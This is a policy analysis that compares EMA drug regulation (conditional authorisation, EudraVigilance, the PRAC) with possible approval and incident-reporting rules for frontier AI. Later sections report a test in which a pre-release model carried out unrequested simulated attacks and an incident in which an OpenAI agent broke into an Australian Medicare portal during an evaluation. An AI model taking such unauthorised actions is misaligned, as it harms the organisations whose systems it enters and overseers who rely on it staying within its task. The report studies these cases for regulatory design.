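The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the AI industry, argued in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) that much of the FDA's value lies in the information it forces companies to produce. It said people miss this when they think of the agency only as a filter for dangerous products. The institute did not recommend simply copying the FDA.

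A drug company has good reasons not to study its own product too closely. Trials are expensive, a bad result hurts sales, and a documented risk can later be used against the company in a lawsuit. Doctors and patients would benefit from the knowledge, but none of them can pay for a large trial alone. The company pays for the trial if it can't sell the drug without one. The results then help people other than the regulator, such as doctors choosing doses and researchers working on the next drug.

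US drug law before 1962 provides a fairly clean test of this argument. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. When the FDA later reviewed about 3,400 products approved under that law, it found about 1,000 of them ineffective. Companies had sold many of these for years, and some doctors presumably suspected that they didn't work, but nobody had been required to find out.

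EU law also rewards companies that pay for trials. For eight years after authorisation, makers of generic copies cannot rely on the original company's data, so competitors don't immediately benefit from it.

The same reluctance is easy to imagine at an AI company. A careful study of how much a model helps an amateur to plan a cyberattack costs money, may delay the release, and leaves the company with an awkward document if it finds that the model helps a lot. Article 55 of the AI Act already obliges developers to evaluate their most capable models, which produces some of this knowledge. A strong disclosure law could produce more without giving anyone a veto. An approval requirement adds the leverage to reject a poor study, because the company cannot earn anything from the product until the regulator is satisfied.

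All this assumes that the studies would measure what matters. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell doubt that they would for frontier models.

### A product without an indication

The CHMP assesses whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular indication, meaning a disease or condition in a particular group of patients. Thalidomide shows why the indication matters. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and thousands of their children were born with severe malformations. In 2008 the Commission authorised it, with strict measures to prevent pregnancy, for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, because the benefit to these patients was great enough to outweigh the risks.

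Unlike a drug, a general-purpose model has no indication. The same model corrects homework, writes software and searches for security holes, and Libnanews points out that it can also receive new tools after its release. It isn't clear which of these benefits a committee should weigh against, say, a small chance that the model helps someone attack a power grid. If the committee counts them all, the benefits of a popular model could outweigh almost any risk, but if it counts none, it has nothing to weigh against the risk. A patient who takes a drug also usually gets both the benefits and the side effects, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model.

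One reply is to state the indication, or intended use, in the application. Libnanews suggests that the file should specify which uses and conditions the evaluators examined, and that a favourable result should not count as approval beyond those limits. A regulator might then approve a model as a chatbot but not as an agent with access to a company's network. This could work where the developer runs the model on its own servers and controls which tools the model can use. It would do little for models whose weights have been downloaded, since anyone can connect those models to whatever tools they like.

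Medicines have a version of this problem, because an indication doesn't fully prevent doctors from prescribing a drug for a condition that the CHMP never assessed. The company must send EMA any data it has on such use. But the decision to prescribe is made by a doctor with professional training and legal liability, whereas most AI users deal with the model directly.

A regulator could instead ignore a model's benefits and ask only whether it is safe enough, as Hinton's October version implies. EASA judges aircraft this way, and it avoids having to add up all of a chatbot's benefits. But AI still has no equivalent of aviation's one-in-a-billion target.

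A more promising approach might be to compare each new model with those already on sale. The committee would ask what benefits and harms the new model could bring that the existing ones can't. This is an inference rather than a proposal from these reports, but it would at least give the committee two things to compare. However, if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the committee could approve every one and end up accepting far more danger than anyone intended.

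The EMA design could also let the committee assess only the dangers and leave the benefits to the Commission. The scientists would report how much a model adds to particular risks and how well its safeguards hold, and the Commission would decide whether Europe should accept the remaining risk. This would make clear that accepting the risk is a political decision. But it would also give the Commission far more discretion than it uses over medicines and make it an obvious target for lobbying by developers.

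## Approving on incomplete evidence: conditional and accelerated authorisation at EMA

Under the EU's standard procedure for medicines, a company is expected to finish its main trials before it applies. Patients with a fatal disease and no good treatment can wait several years for a drug that probably works. Since 2006 the EU has therefore also granted conditional marketing authorisations, which let a company sell a medicine for one year at a time while it collects the missing evidence. The idea is appealing for frontier AI, where the evidence is nearly always incomplete, but its record in medicine is mixed.

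### Four tests and a one-year term

The route is open to medicines for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, for rare diseases and for public health emergencies. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first ten years, lists four tests that such a medicine has to pass:

- On the data available so far, its benefits outweigh its risks.
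- The company will probably be able to supply comprehensive data later.
- The medicine meets an unmet medical need. Either no satisfactory treatment exists, or the new one would be a major improvement.
- The benefit of having the medicine on the market now outweighs the risk that comes from the missing data.

Most unsuccessful applications fail the first test, which allows incomplete evidence but still requires it to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 19 of the 22 unsuccessful applications that the European Medicines Agency examined, the CHMP was not convinced that they did. The companies withdrew the other three after late findings from trials that were still running. *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* reports the same main reason for failure in 2021–2025.

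In return for early approval, the company accepts specific obligations, which PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation* describes as duties to finish studies already under way or to start new ones. The authorisation states each obligation and its deadline, and both are public. Under a European Commission regulation (2006), the company must apply for renewal six months before its one-year authorisation expires and send an interim report with the application. The authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides on the renewal, which later mattered a lot in the case of Translarna.

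Once the company has supplied the missing data, the Commission can convert the permission into a standard authorisation. If the results are bad, or never arrive, the Commission can refuse to renew the permission or revoke it.

### Faster procedures, and what the reform changes

EMA has several other ways of getting medicines to patients sooner, which people often confuse with conditional authorisation. Accelerated assessment shortens the CHMP's time limit from 210 to 150 days without lowering the standard of evidence. PRIME, short for priority medicines, gives companies closer advice from EMA while they are still developing promising medicines. In a rolling review, the CHMP reads each part of the dossier as the company finishes it. All of these affect the timetable, and any of them can lead to either a standard or a conditional authorisation.

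Authorisation under exceptional circumstances also allows weaker evidence, but the European Commission reserves it for medicines for which a full dossier will normally never be possible, for example because too few people have the disease. A conditional authorisation is granted on the expectation that the missing data can be obtained.

Accelerated assessment stays at 150 days after the December 2026 reform, according to *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), a set of slides by DG SANTE, the Commission's health department. Because the standard assessment falls to 180 days, the accelerated route will save 30 days instead of 60. *EU-Arzneimittelreform* (2026), a statement by the Austrian pharmaceutical industry association PHARMIG, confirms that the published law also gives a legal basis to PRIME, which until now rested mainly on EMA's own guidance.

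The reform changes rolling review more. EMA has generally kept rolling review for public health emergencies, but according to A&O Shearman's *Getting Ready For The EU Pharma Package Part 3* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the provisional text, the reform extends it to medicines that address an unmet need and are of major public health interest, and to certain antimicrobials.

The compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) allows conditional authorisation for new uses of a medicine already on sale as well as for new medicines. If EMA concludes that a company has not met its obligations, the Commission must vary, suspend or revoke the authorisation. DG SANTE expects the Commission to adopt the detailed rules by late 2028.

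### How often companies deliver the missing evidence

Between July 2006 and June 2016 the EU granted 30 conditional authorisations. According to the European Medicines Agency, 11 of them had become standard authorisations by the end of that period, 17 were still conditional, and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons. The Commission had not revoked or suspended any. Conversion took about four years on average and ranged from six months to just over seven years.

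The review measures punctuality against the deadline after any extension, so a company that meets a new date counts as on time even though doctors have waited longer for the result. By this measure, companies submitted 20 of 57 completed obligations more than a month early and only four more than a month late. EMA had extended the deadlines for 24 of the 83 obligations reviewed, 11 of them by more than a year. The usual reason was that the company had trouble recruiting patients or starting the study, but some extensions followed good news, such as patients living longer than expected.

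The review also found that in 16 of the 30 cases, conditional authorisation came up only during the assessment or at re-examination. Many of these companies had therefore applied for full approval with evidence that fell short. This isn't necessarily bad, since the CHMP got a commitment to further studies that it might not have had otherwise. But it shows how a committee that would rather not refuse a medicine can use conditional approval as a compromise.

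*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, an independent comparison of EMA with the FDA, is less positive about deadlines. It followed cancer drugs for a median of about seven years. By December 2018, half of the EMA approvals that came with clinical obligations had met all of them, but only one had met them all on time. The other half still had open obligations, all behind schedule. The median delay was ten months at EMA and zero at the FDA, although the FDA's figure includes five cases in which the agency released the company from the obligation.

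These percentages come from only about a dozen EMA approvals. Still, the delays favour the conditional route, with a median of six months for obligations attached to conditional authorisations and 29 months for those attached to ordinary ones. Companies may act faster when they have to renew an authorisation every year than when it is permanent.

The newest count is in *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026). In those six years the EU authorised 530 medicines, 47 of them conditionally, and 26 of the 47 were cancer drugs. By March 2025, ten of the cancer drugs had standard authorisations, two had left the market and 14 were still conditional. The median time until a drug converted or left the market was 4.46 years, so the process does not seem to have become quicker since the first decade.

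The evidence behind these drugs was weak by ordinary standards. Of the 28 main studies, 26 had no comparison group. All the studies measured a surrogate endpoint, a result such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for living longer or feeling better. The median study had about 100 patients. For nine of the 26 drugs, the last obligation was due more than five years after approval.

Companies can also earn money from a drug that has only conditional authorisation. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues found that Spain's public health system pays for 22 of the 26 drugs. Regulators therefore lose much of their leverage to make companies pay for good studies as soon as a drug is conditionally authorised.

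### A vaccine, a liver drug and a muscle drug

The BioNTech and Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine was a major success for the scheme. EMA began a rolling review of laboratory data on 6 October 2020, while the main trial of about 44,000 people was still running. The companies applied formally around the end of November. The CHMP gave a positive opinion on 21 December, and the Commission granted the conditional authorisation the same day. The formal assessment took three weeks because the committee had already read much of the file. EMA did not use accelerated assessment for any of the authorised COVID-19 vaccines (*Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration*).

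The companies still had to provide longer follow-up of trial participants and more manufacturing data. They supplied enough for the Commission to convert the conditional authorisation to a standard one in October 2022. Much of this went well for reasons that will rarely recur. The virus was so widespread that the trial produced a clear result within months, and EMA postponed other work to free its experts.

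The later study may fail to confirm a drug's benefit, as it did with Ocaliva. The Commission approved Ocaliva in December 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a rare disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The drug improved blood markers of the disease, but the company had to run a further trial to find out whether it also prevented liver failure, transplants and deaths. In that trial, patients on Ocaliva did no better than patients on placebo.

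The company replied that some patients in the placebo group had left to take Ocaliva, which their doctors could by then prescribe, and that this had blurred the comparison. It had a point, and early approval of any drug can damage the study that is supposed to justify the approval. *Payers' Views of the Changes Arising through the Possible Adoption* warns that companies often struggle to recruit patients for studies after authorisation. Few people will accept a fifty-fifty chance of a placebo when they can get the drug from a pharmacy.

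The CHMP was not persuaded, and in June 2024 it recommended revoking Ocaliva's authorisation. The Commission did so at the end of August. Within days the EU's General Court suspended that decision at the company's request. The revocation took effect only when the court lifted the suspension in late November, by which time Ocaliva had been on sale for almost eight years.

Translarna took even longer. It is a drug for boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease, caused by a particular mutation. The CHMP first opposed authorisation but changed its mind on re-examination, and the Commission granted a conditional authorisation in July 2014. A larger trial in 2015 missed its main goal. The CHMP asked for another placebo-controlled trial but still recommended renewal each time. That trial also missed its main goal, although the company, PTC Therapeutics, pointed to better results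 across all the patients in it.

In September 2023 the CHMP recommended against renewing Translarna's authorisation, and it confirmed this in January 2024 after a re-examination. In May the Commission sent the opinion back and asked the committee to reconsider all the evidence, including data from a patient registry. The CHMP reached the same conclusion in June and confirmed it in October. The Commission refused renewal on 28 March 2025. An authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides, so PTC could keep selling Translarna for eighteen months after the committee's first negative opinion. According to PTC, the Commission added that individual countries could still use exceptions in the law to keep supplying it.

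It would be unfair to put all this down to weakness alone, because families whose sons could still walk were begging regulators not to take the drug away, and the evidence was ambiguous rather than plainly negative. Still, designers of conditional permissions should not assume that a failed study will end them promptly.

The Commission and the companies have ended other authorisations with less trouble. *Trends in orphan medicinal products approvals in the European Union between 2010–2022* records that the EU withdrew olaratumab, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, after a final trial showed that it did not prolong survival. Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list one cancer drug, belantamab mafodotin, that left the market after a recommendation not to renew its authorisation.

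### A conditional authorisation for a frontier model

The published proposals for drug-style approval of AI mostly describe the standard procedure, so applying the conditional procedure to a frontier model is an inference. Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds security holes in software far better than anything on sale. Hospitals and power companies could use it to repair their systems before attackers find the same holes. The developer has measured what the model can do but hasn't finished testing whether the model's safeguards withstand determined attempts to break them.

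This model plausibly meets an unmet need, because its intended customers have no satisfactory alternative and waiting leaves them exposed. The committee could let the developer sell it only to those customers, which would stop a developer from citing hospitals' needs to get approval and then selling the model to everyone. A model that writes slightly better code than its rivals would rightly fail the unmet-need test, since Europeans lose little by waiting for the remaining evidence.

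The specific obligations would set out required studies and their deadlines. For example, an outside team might have two months to attack the safeguards and report to the agency, and the developer might have four months to analyse how its approved customers had used the model. The agency would publish both obligations and, later, whether the developer had met them. Article 55 of the AI Act sets no such studies or deadlines.

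The renewal rules would need the most change from the medical version. A year is a long time for a frontier model, and 4.46 years is longer than almost any of them stays on the market. Renewal every three months seems more realistic. The obligations would also have to pass to the model's successor, or a developer could escape an awkward study by releasing a new version. Drug companies can't do this so easily, because a new molecule needs its own authorisation and usually years of trials.

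The expiry date is still the best feature to copy, because a developer's permission would end unless it applied for an extension. To keep that advantage, AI law should drop the rule that kept Translarna authorised while its renewal was in dispute. During such a dispute, an AI developer could instead serve existing customers for a short fixed period but take on no new ones.

Conditional authorisation would be difficult to apply to frontier AI because in medicine it works as an exception. Fewer than one in ten of the medicines authorised in 2017–2022 took that route, and the CHMP knows what a complete dossier looks like because it sees dozens of them. Nobody has yet agreed what complete evidence would be for a frontier model, so nearly every application would be conditional, and it is hard to say what evidence would be enough to complete one.

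The second legal test, whether the company can realistically produce the missing data, helps a little here. Some questions about a model may be impossible to settle with any known method. Such a model would resemble a medicine authorised under exceptional circumstances. An agency should then say openly that the uncertainty will remain, and decide on that basis, rather than order a study that can't resolve it.

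### OpenAI's conditions for Astra, and a question from the FDA

The closest thing so far to a conditional release of a frontier model came from a company, OpenAI. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations and said ChatGPT subscribers and business customers would get access over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

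Some of this looks like what the CHMP would do. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous use to people with a reason for it and planned to widen access later. But OpenAI judged its own evidence, chose the restrictions and decides when to relax them. It can change its mind without asking a public authority. The general public got access only days after the first customers, which left little time to learn from the first group.

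Results from outside testing of Astra also reached the public late. The Next Web reported the UK AI Security Institute's findings on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute tested a pre-release version whose cyber safeguards OpenAI had switched off. The model carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The released version has those safeguards, so the figure doesn't measure the danger to the public. But under a conditional authorisation, the committee would have had a result like this when it chose the conditions, and would have had to explain in its published assessment how it dealt with the result.

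In August 2026 the FDA asked in a discussion paper whether it could similarly accept more uncertainty about medical devices that use generative AI before they are sold, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The reasoning, according to Mondaq (2026), is that tests before sale will probably miss some of such a device's behaviour, because its answers vary and it may change when another company updates the model inside it.

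*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says the monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests at regular intervals and having clinicians review samples of the device's real output. Both would make good specific obligations for a frontier model. But the devices are an easier case because each has an intended medical use, and the manufacturer would test the finished device for that use rather than the general-purpose model underneath.

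FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that it proposes no policy, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that earlier FDA guidance suggested that data collected after a device goes on sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. The record of conditionally approved cancer drugs gives the agency some reason for caution.

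### Taking a model back

The main objection to conditional approval of AI is that an authority can't easily withdraw a product once people depend on it. The Ocaliva and Translarna cases support this objection, and AI would add other kinds of dependence. A company that builds its customer service around a model has to retest the whole system when the model changes. Individual users also get attached to models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

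On the other hand, developers retire old models all the time, and businesses cope because they get notice and a replacement. A developer can also switch off a model on its own servers more easily than a drug company can recall pills from people's bathrooms. An agency could make this easier by requiring the developer to keep an older, fully approved model available until the new one has a standard authorisation. Most customers of a frontier model also have a tolerable alternative, unlike the families who fought for Translarna. (The customers with the strongest claim to an unmet need are, awkwardly, the ones who would find withdrawal hardest.)

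The speed of harm is a more serious problem than attachment. A weak cancer drug harms patients one at a time, and a trial can detect the harm before most patients have taken the drug. A model that helps one group disable a power grid may do most of its damage in a single event, before any renewal is due. Conditional approval therefore suits risks that appear gradually and in small amounts, such as unreliable advice or a rising number of minor intrusions. Where the missing evidence concerns a possible catastrophe, the regulator should normally refuse approval under the fourth legal test, because access a few months earlier is rarely worth that risk.

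Withdrawing authorisation doesn't work once a model's weights are published, because it doesn't reliably protect even future users. Gene therapies are a partial parallel, since doctors give them once and can't remove them from the patient. EMA has nonetheless accepted conditional authorisation for them. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* counts eleven gene therapies authorised this way, and for the haemophilia treatments among them, the obligations mainly required longer follow-up of patients. Revoking such an authorisation does nothing for people already treated, but it does protect future patients.

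The simplest answer would be to bar developers from publishing a model's weights under a conditional authorisation, so that they keep control of the model until they have supplied the missing evidence. That would delay outside researchers who study the weights, and it would most affect companies whose business is open models. It would also do little to stop developers outside Europe from publishing weights, which Europeans could then download.

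## Watching products after approval: the PRAC and EudraVigilance

Most trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a company that tests it on 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single case is hard to tell from coincidence. Medicines regulators therefore rely on pharmacovigilance, the collection and assessment of reports of harm from medicines already in use. In the EU these reports go into EudraVigilance, a database that EMA runs. EMA's safety committee, the PRAC, then assesses whether a medicine is likely to be the cause and recommends what to do.

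The PRAC started work in 2012, after a reform that owed much to the scandal over Mediator, a French diabetes drug that doctors also prescribed for weight loss. Mediator damaged heart valves, yet it stayed on sale from 1976 to 2009, and French estimates of the deaths range from about 500 to 2,000. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, noticed the valve damage among patients at her hospital and fought to have the drug withdrawn.

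### From one patient to a new label

Suppose a patient in Lisbon starts to hallucinate while taking vortioxetine, an antidepressant. The patient or the doctor can report this to the national medicines authority or to the company. They only need to suspect that the drug caused the hallucinations. If the reaction is serious, for instance if the patient had to go to hospital, whoever receives the report has 15 days to send it to EudraVigilance. For other reactions, the European Medicines Agency gives a limit of 90 days. Companies must send serious reactions from anywhere in the world, but non-serious ones only from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), according to the European Medicines Agency's *EudraVigilance*.

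The database uses a standard medical vocabulary called MedDRA, as the patient-education organisation EUPATI explains. A Portuguese doctor's "seeing things" and a Finnish doctor's "visual hallucinations" can therefore be recorded under the same term. A second dictionary identifies the product by details such as name, company, strength and form. It had 1,434,187 entries at the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). EMA also has to look for duplicates, since a patient and a doctor may report the same event. It checked about 203,000 suspected duplicate pairs in 2025.

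EMA does the screening for centrally authorised medicines such as vortioxetine, and national authorities divide most other active substances among themselves. Software lists the combinations of drug and reaction that turn up unusually often, and reviewers read the cases behind them. A combination that looks worth investigating becomes a signal, which means information about a reaction that a medicine may have caused. The PRAC member responsible for the drug has to confirm the signal before the full committee assesses it. In 2025, the PRAC assessed hallucinations with vortioxetine and recommended changing the product information for doctors and patients.

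Few reports lead to regulatory action. EudraVigilance received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, including updates to earlier reports. EMA's reviewers examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, about two thirds of them from the database and most of the rest from scientific articles. They closed about three quarters without further action and sent only 33 to the PRAC. National authorities sent another 27. By the end of the year, 26 of these 60 signals had led to a recommendation to change the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and the PRAC was still working on 21.

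The remaining signal led to a referral, a full review of a medicine's benefits and risks. It concerned Ixchiq, a vaccine against the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* reports that 17 serious reactions in people aged 62 to 89, two of them fatal, prompted the review. In May 2025 EMA temporarily advised against giving the vaccine to people aged 65 and over. It lifted that restriction in July, but told doctors to use the vaccine only where the risk of infection was significant.

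The PRAC can also recommend suspending or revoking an authorisation. For centrally authorised medicines, its recommendation goes to the CHMP and then to the Commission for a decision. Milder measures sometimes fail first, since a new label works only if people read it and change what they do. In 2013 EU authorities restricted hydroxyethyl starch, an infusion for patients who have lost blood, because it could damage the kidneys of critically ill patients and increase their risk of death. Some hospitals went on giving it to those patients, even after further controls in 2018. The PRAC recommended suspension in 2022, and the Commission ordered it.

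### The reporting odds ratio

EudraVigilance does not contain the number of people who take each drug. A hundred reports of dizziness could be alarming for a rarely used drug and trivial for a common painkiller. The screening software therefore compares reports with other reports, using a measure called the reporting odds ratio. In this invented example, the database holds 1,000 reports for one drug and 99,000 for all the others:

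| | Reports of the reaction | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 |

For the drug, there is one report of the reaction for every 49 reports of something else. For all other drugs, the figure is one for every 494. The reporting odds ratio divides the first odds by the second:

ad/bc = (20 × 98,800) / (980 × 200) ≈ 10

The reaction is about ten times as prominent among this drug's reports as among the others. Twenty reports aren't many, so the software also calculates a 95% confidence interval. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), here about 0.24, which gives an interval from about 6 to 16. With only two reports of the reaction among 100 for the drug, the ratio would still be 10, but the interval would run from about 2.5 to 41. EMA's usual rule requires the lower end of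 the interval to be above 1 and the reaction to have been reported at least three times for a drug under additional monitoring, or five times for any other drug.

The ratio is calculated from reports, and most patients who took the drug never appear in the database, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that patients on the drug are ten times as likely to suffer the reaction. An antidepressant may attract many reports of suicidal thoughts because depressed people take it. A news story about a side effect can double the reports within weeks. The ratio also depends on what else people report, so a drug with few other reported side effects gets a higher ratio for the same reaction.

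Real signals can also disappear. If another product in the example produced 1,800 more reports of the same reaction, c would rise to 2,000 and the drug's ratio would fall to about 1, although nothing about the drug had changed. Statisticians call this masking, and EMA has examined whether the large number of COVID-19 vaccine reports caused it.

So besides the ratio, the PRAC considers whether the reaction began soon after the first dose, stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and came back when the patient took it again. It also considers whether other illnesses or drugs could explain the case, and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism. If too much doubt remains, it can ask for a proper study.

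### Looking for harm without waiting for reports

Companies also have to look for problems themselves, starting with the risk management plan they submit with the application. The plan lists the known risks, the suspected risks and the gaps in the evidence, such as a lack of data on pregnant women, and sets out what the company will do about each. A warning in the product information is enough for most risks, but some drugs require more, such as regular blood tests for patients.

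After approval, the company writes periodic safety update reports, which weigh everything it has learned about the medicine's risks against its benefits. By default, these are due every six months for the first two years, every year for the next two, and every three years after that, although EMA can set a different schedule for a particular substance. Similarly, under the AI Act's Code of Practice, AI companies update their Model Reports every six months.

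The authorities can also require a company to run a post-authorisation safety study, for example one that follows thousands of users through health records and compares them with similar people who take another drug. A study like this shows how many people took the drug, which EudraVigilance doesn't. Companies with conditional authorisations may have to do such studies as specific obligations, but an authority can also order one for a fully authorised medicine. The PRAC normally reviews the plan for a required study before the company starts, so the company can't quietly choose a weak design.

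### How well it works

Doctors and patients fail to report most side effects. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), and in the median study 94% of reactions went unreported. In general practice, the more serious reactions were reported more often, but around 80% still went unreported. These figures predate the PRAC, and the EU has since made it easier for patients to report directly. But patients' reports fell by 11% in 2025, to 113,300. The odds ratio is also less reliable because under-reporting varies between drugs and reactions. Doctors are more likely to report a strange reaction to a new drug than a familiar one to an old drug.

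The system can still work quickly, as it did with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which the Commission authorised on 29 January 2021. In early March several countries reported blood clots in people who had recently received it. By 10 March EMA knew of 30 cases among nearly five million vaccinated people, no more than it would expect without a vaccine. But a few patients had clots together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, which is a very unusual combination. Some of these clots were in the veins that drain the brain.

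At the normal rate of the disease, EMA would have expected about 1.35 cases of these brain clots by mid-March among people under 50 within two weeks of vaccination, but it had reports of 12. On 18 March the PRAC said a link was possible, and on 7 April it recommended listing clots combined with low platelets as a very rare side effect. The recommendation came less than ten weeks after authorisation, and the harm was too rare for the vaccine's trials to detect reliably.

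Conditions for detecting the problem were unusually good, because doctors were watching closely and authorities knew roughly how many people had received the vaccine. The case also shows why the vocabulary has to be precise. A count of all "blood clots" would have missed the problem, which was visible only in a particular kind of clot.

Companies have found few signals in EudraVigilance on their own. In a pilot that began in 2018, some had to monitor the database for selected substances. By the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency, companies had sent 61 separate signal notifications. Authorities considered 13 of them valid, and only one led to a PRAC evaluation. The EU has since dropped the requirement. The count leaves out findings that companies reported in other ways, such as in periodic reports, so it probably understates their contribution. Even so, the low count is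 a good reason not to leave the search for harm entirely to the company that sells the product.

### The reporting deadlines for AI

Article 55 of the AI Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", but doesn't set a number of days. The Code of Practice does, in the text published as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Article 73 of the Act has its own deadlines for high-risk AI systems, whose providers report to national authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the wording. The two sets of deadlines largely match:

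| Type of harm | Code of Practice, for models with systemic risk | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, for example to health, property or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

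Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The first report can leave out the root cause. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Article 73's current effect is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the duty to report incidents as in force since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so national authorities may receive few reports until those duties apply. The AI Office will receive the reports for systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission published draft guidance and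 a reporting template in September 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The AI deadlines are mostly shorter than those for medicines, which makes sense because other copies of a model may be behaving the same way elsewhere. But they cover only serious incidents. About a quarter of the reports EudraVigilance received in 2025 concerned non-serious reactions, which can be the first sign of something worse. Under the Code, companies report data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, and only if the near misses seem connected to it.

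### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia is a realistic test of these deadlines. On 18 June 2026 (already 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal evaluation. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. This account comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government emails and text messages. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

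OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past runs after the attack on Hugging Face. The company told the Australian government on 10 September. It needed the time to spend on "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said it was better to inform people "even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

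None of the European deadlines bound OpenAI here, because the breach happened in Australia and during internal testing. If they had applied, and assuming the breach was serious and OpenAI became aware of it on 12 August, the Code's five-day limit would have expired on 17 August, 24 days before the government heard anything. Even the 15 days that a drug company gets would have run out on 27 August. A firm deadline for a partial report would have addressed the delay that Kwon regretted.

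OpenAI could have argued, though, that the breach wasn't serious. Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If the breach wasn't serious, the Code would have required no report. Under the 90-day limit for non-serious drug reactions, OpenAI would have had until 10 November, so its email would have been two months early. An AI rule should probably treat any break-in by an agent as reportable, even if the stolen files are unimportant, because the agent's behaviour matters more than what it found.

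The longest delay was the roughly eight weeks between the breach and OpenAI's record of it. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware of a breach would not have covered that period, and it gives developers no reason to look harder. A duty to monitor would remedy that. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

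The government also lost time. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Drug companies, by contrast, send their reports through a single electronic gateway that EMA and the national authorities check routinely. The Code has developers report to the AI Office and national authorities but sets no deadline for telling an organisation that a model has broken into its systems.

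### What an AI version would lack

Researchers have proposed something like pharmacovigilance for AI. In a 2021 article in *JAMA Network Open*, Peter Embi, a specialist in medical informatics, used the word "algorithmovigilance" to mean monitoring, understanding and preventing harm from algorithms in health care. He worried that an algorithm may work well in one hospital and badly in another, or worse for some groups of patients than for others, so testing it before its introduction isn't enough. His proposal covers only health care, where hospitals know which algorithms they have bought and doctors can check the results.

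There are public collections of incidents for AI in general. Sean McGregor described one of the first, the AI Incident Database, in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2021). Anyone can submit cases to it, mostly from press reports, and editors sort them. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. Both are useful for learning what can go wrong, but the number of entries depends as much on what journalists cover as on what AI systems do. Neither could have listed the Medicare breach before it became public in September.

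To do what EudraVigilance does, an authority would first need a shared vocabulary of harms. The brain clots in 2021 suggest how important such a vocabulary can be. The OECD proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria in 2025, but AI has nothing as detailed or as widely used as MedDRA. One company may report "unexpected tool use" where another would report "unauthorised access", and a regulator who added up the reports would not notice that they described the same kind of incident.

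It's also unclear what counts as one product. A model can keep its name while the developer changes its weights, instructions or safeguards, and according to the Code's glossary, many versions of a model may exist with different tools. A customer who complains about an airline's chatbot probably doesn't know which company's model it uses. An authority could require every version to have an identifier that appears in each incident report. This wouldn't be hard for developers, but businesses that build on their models would have to pass the identifier on.

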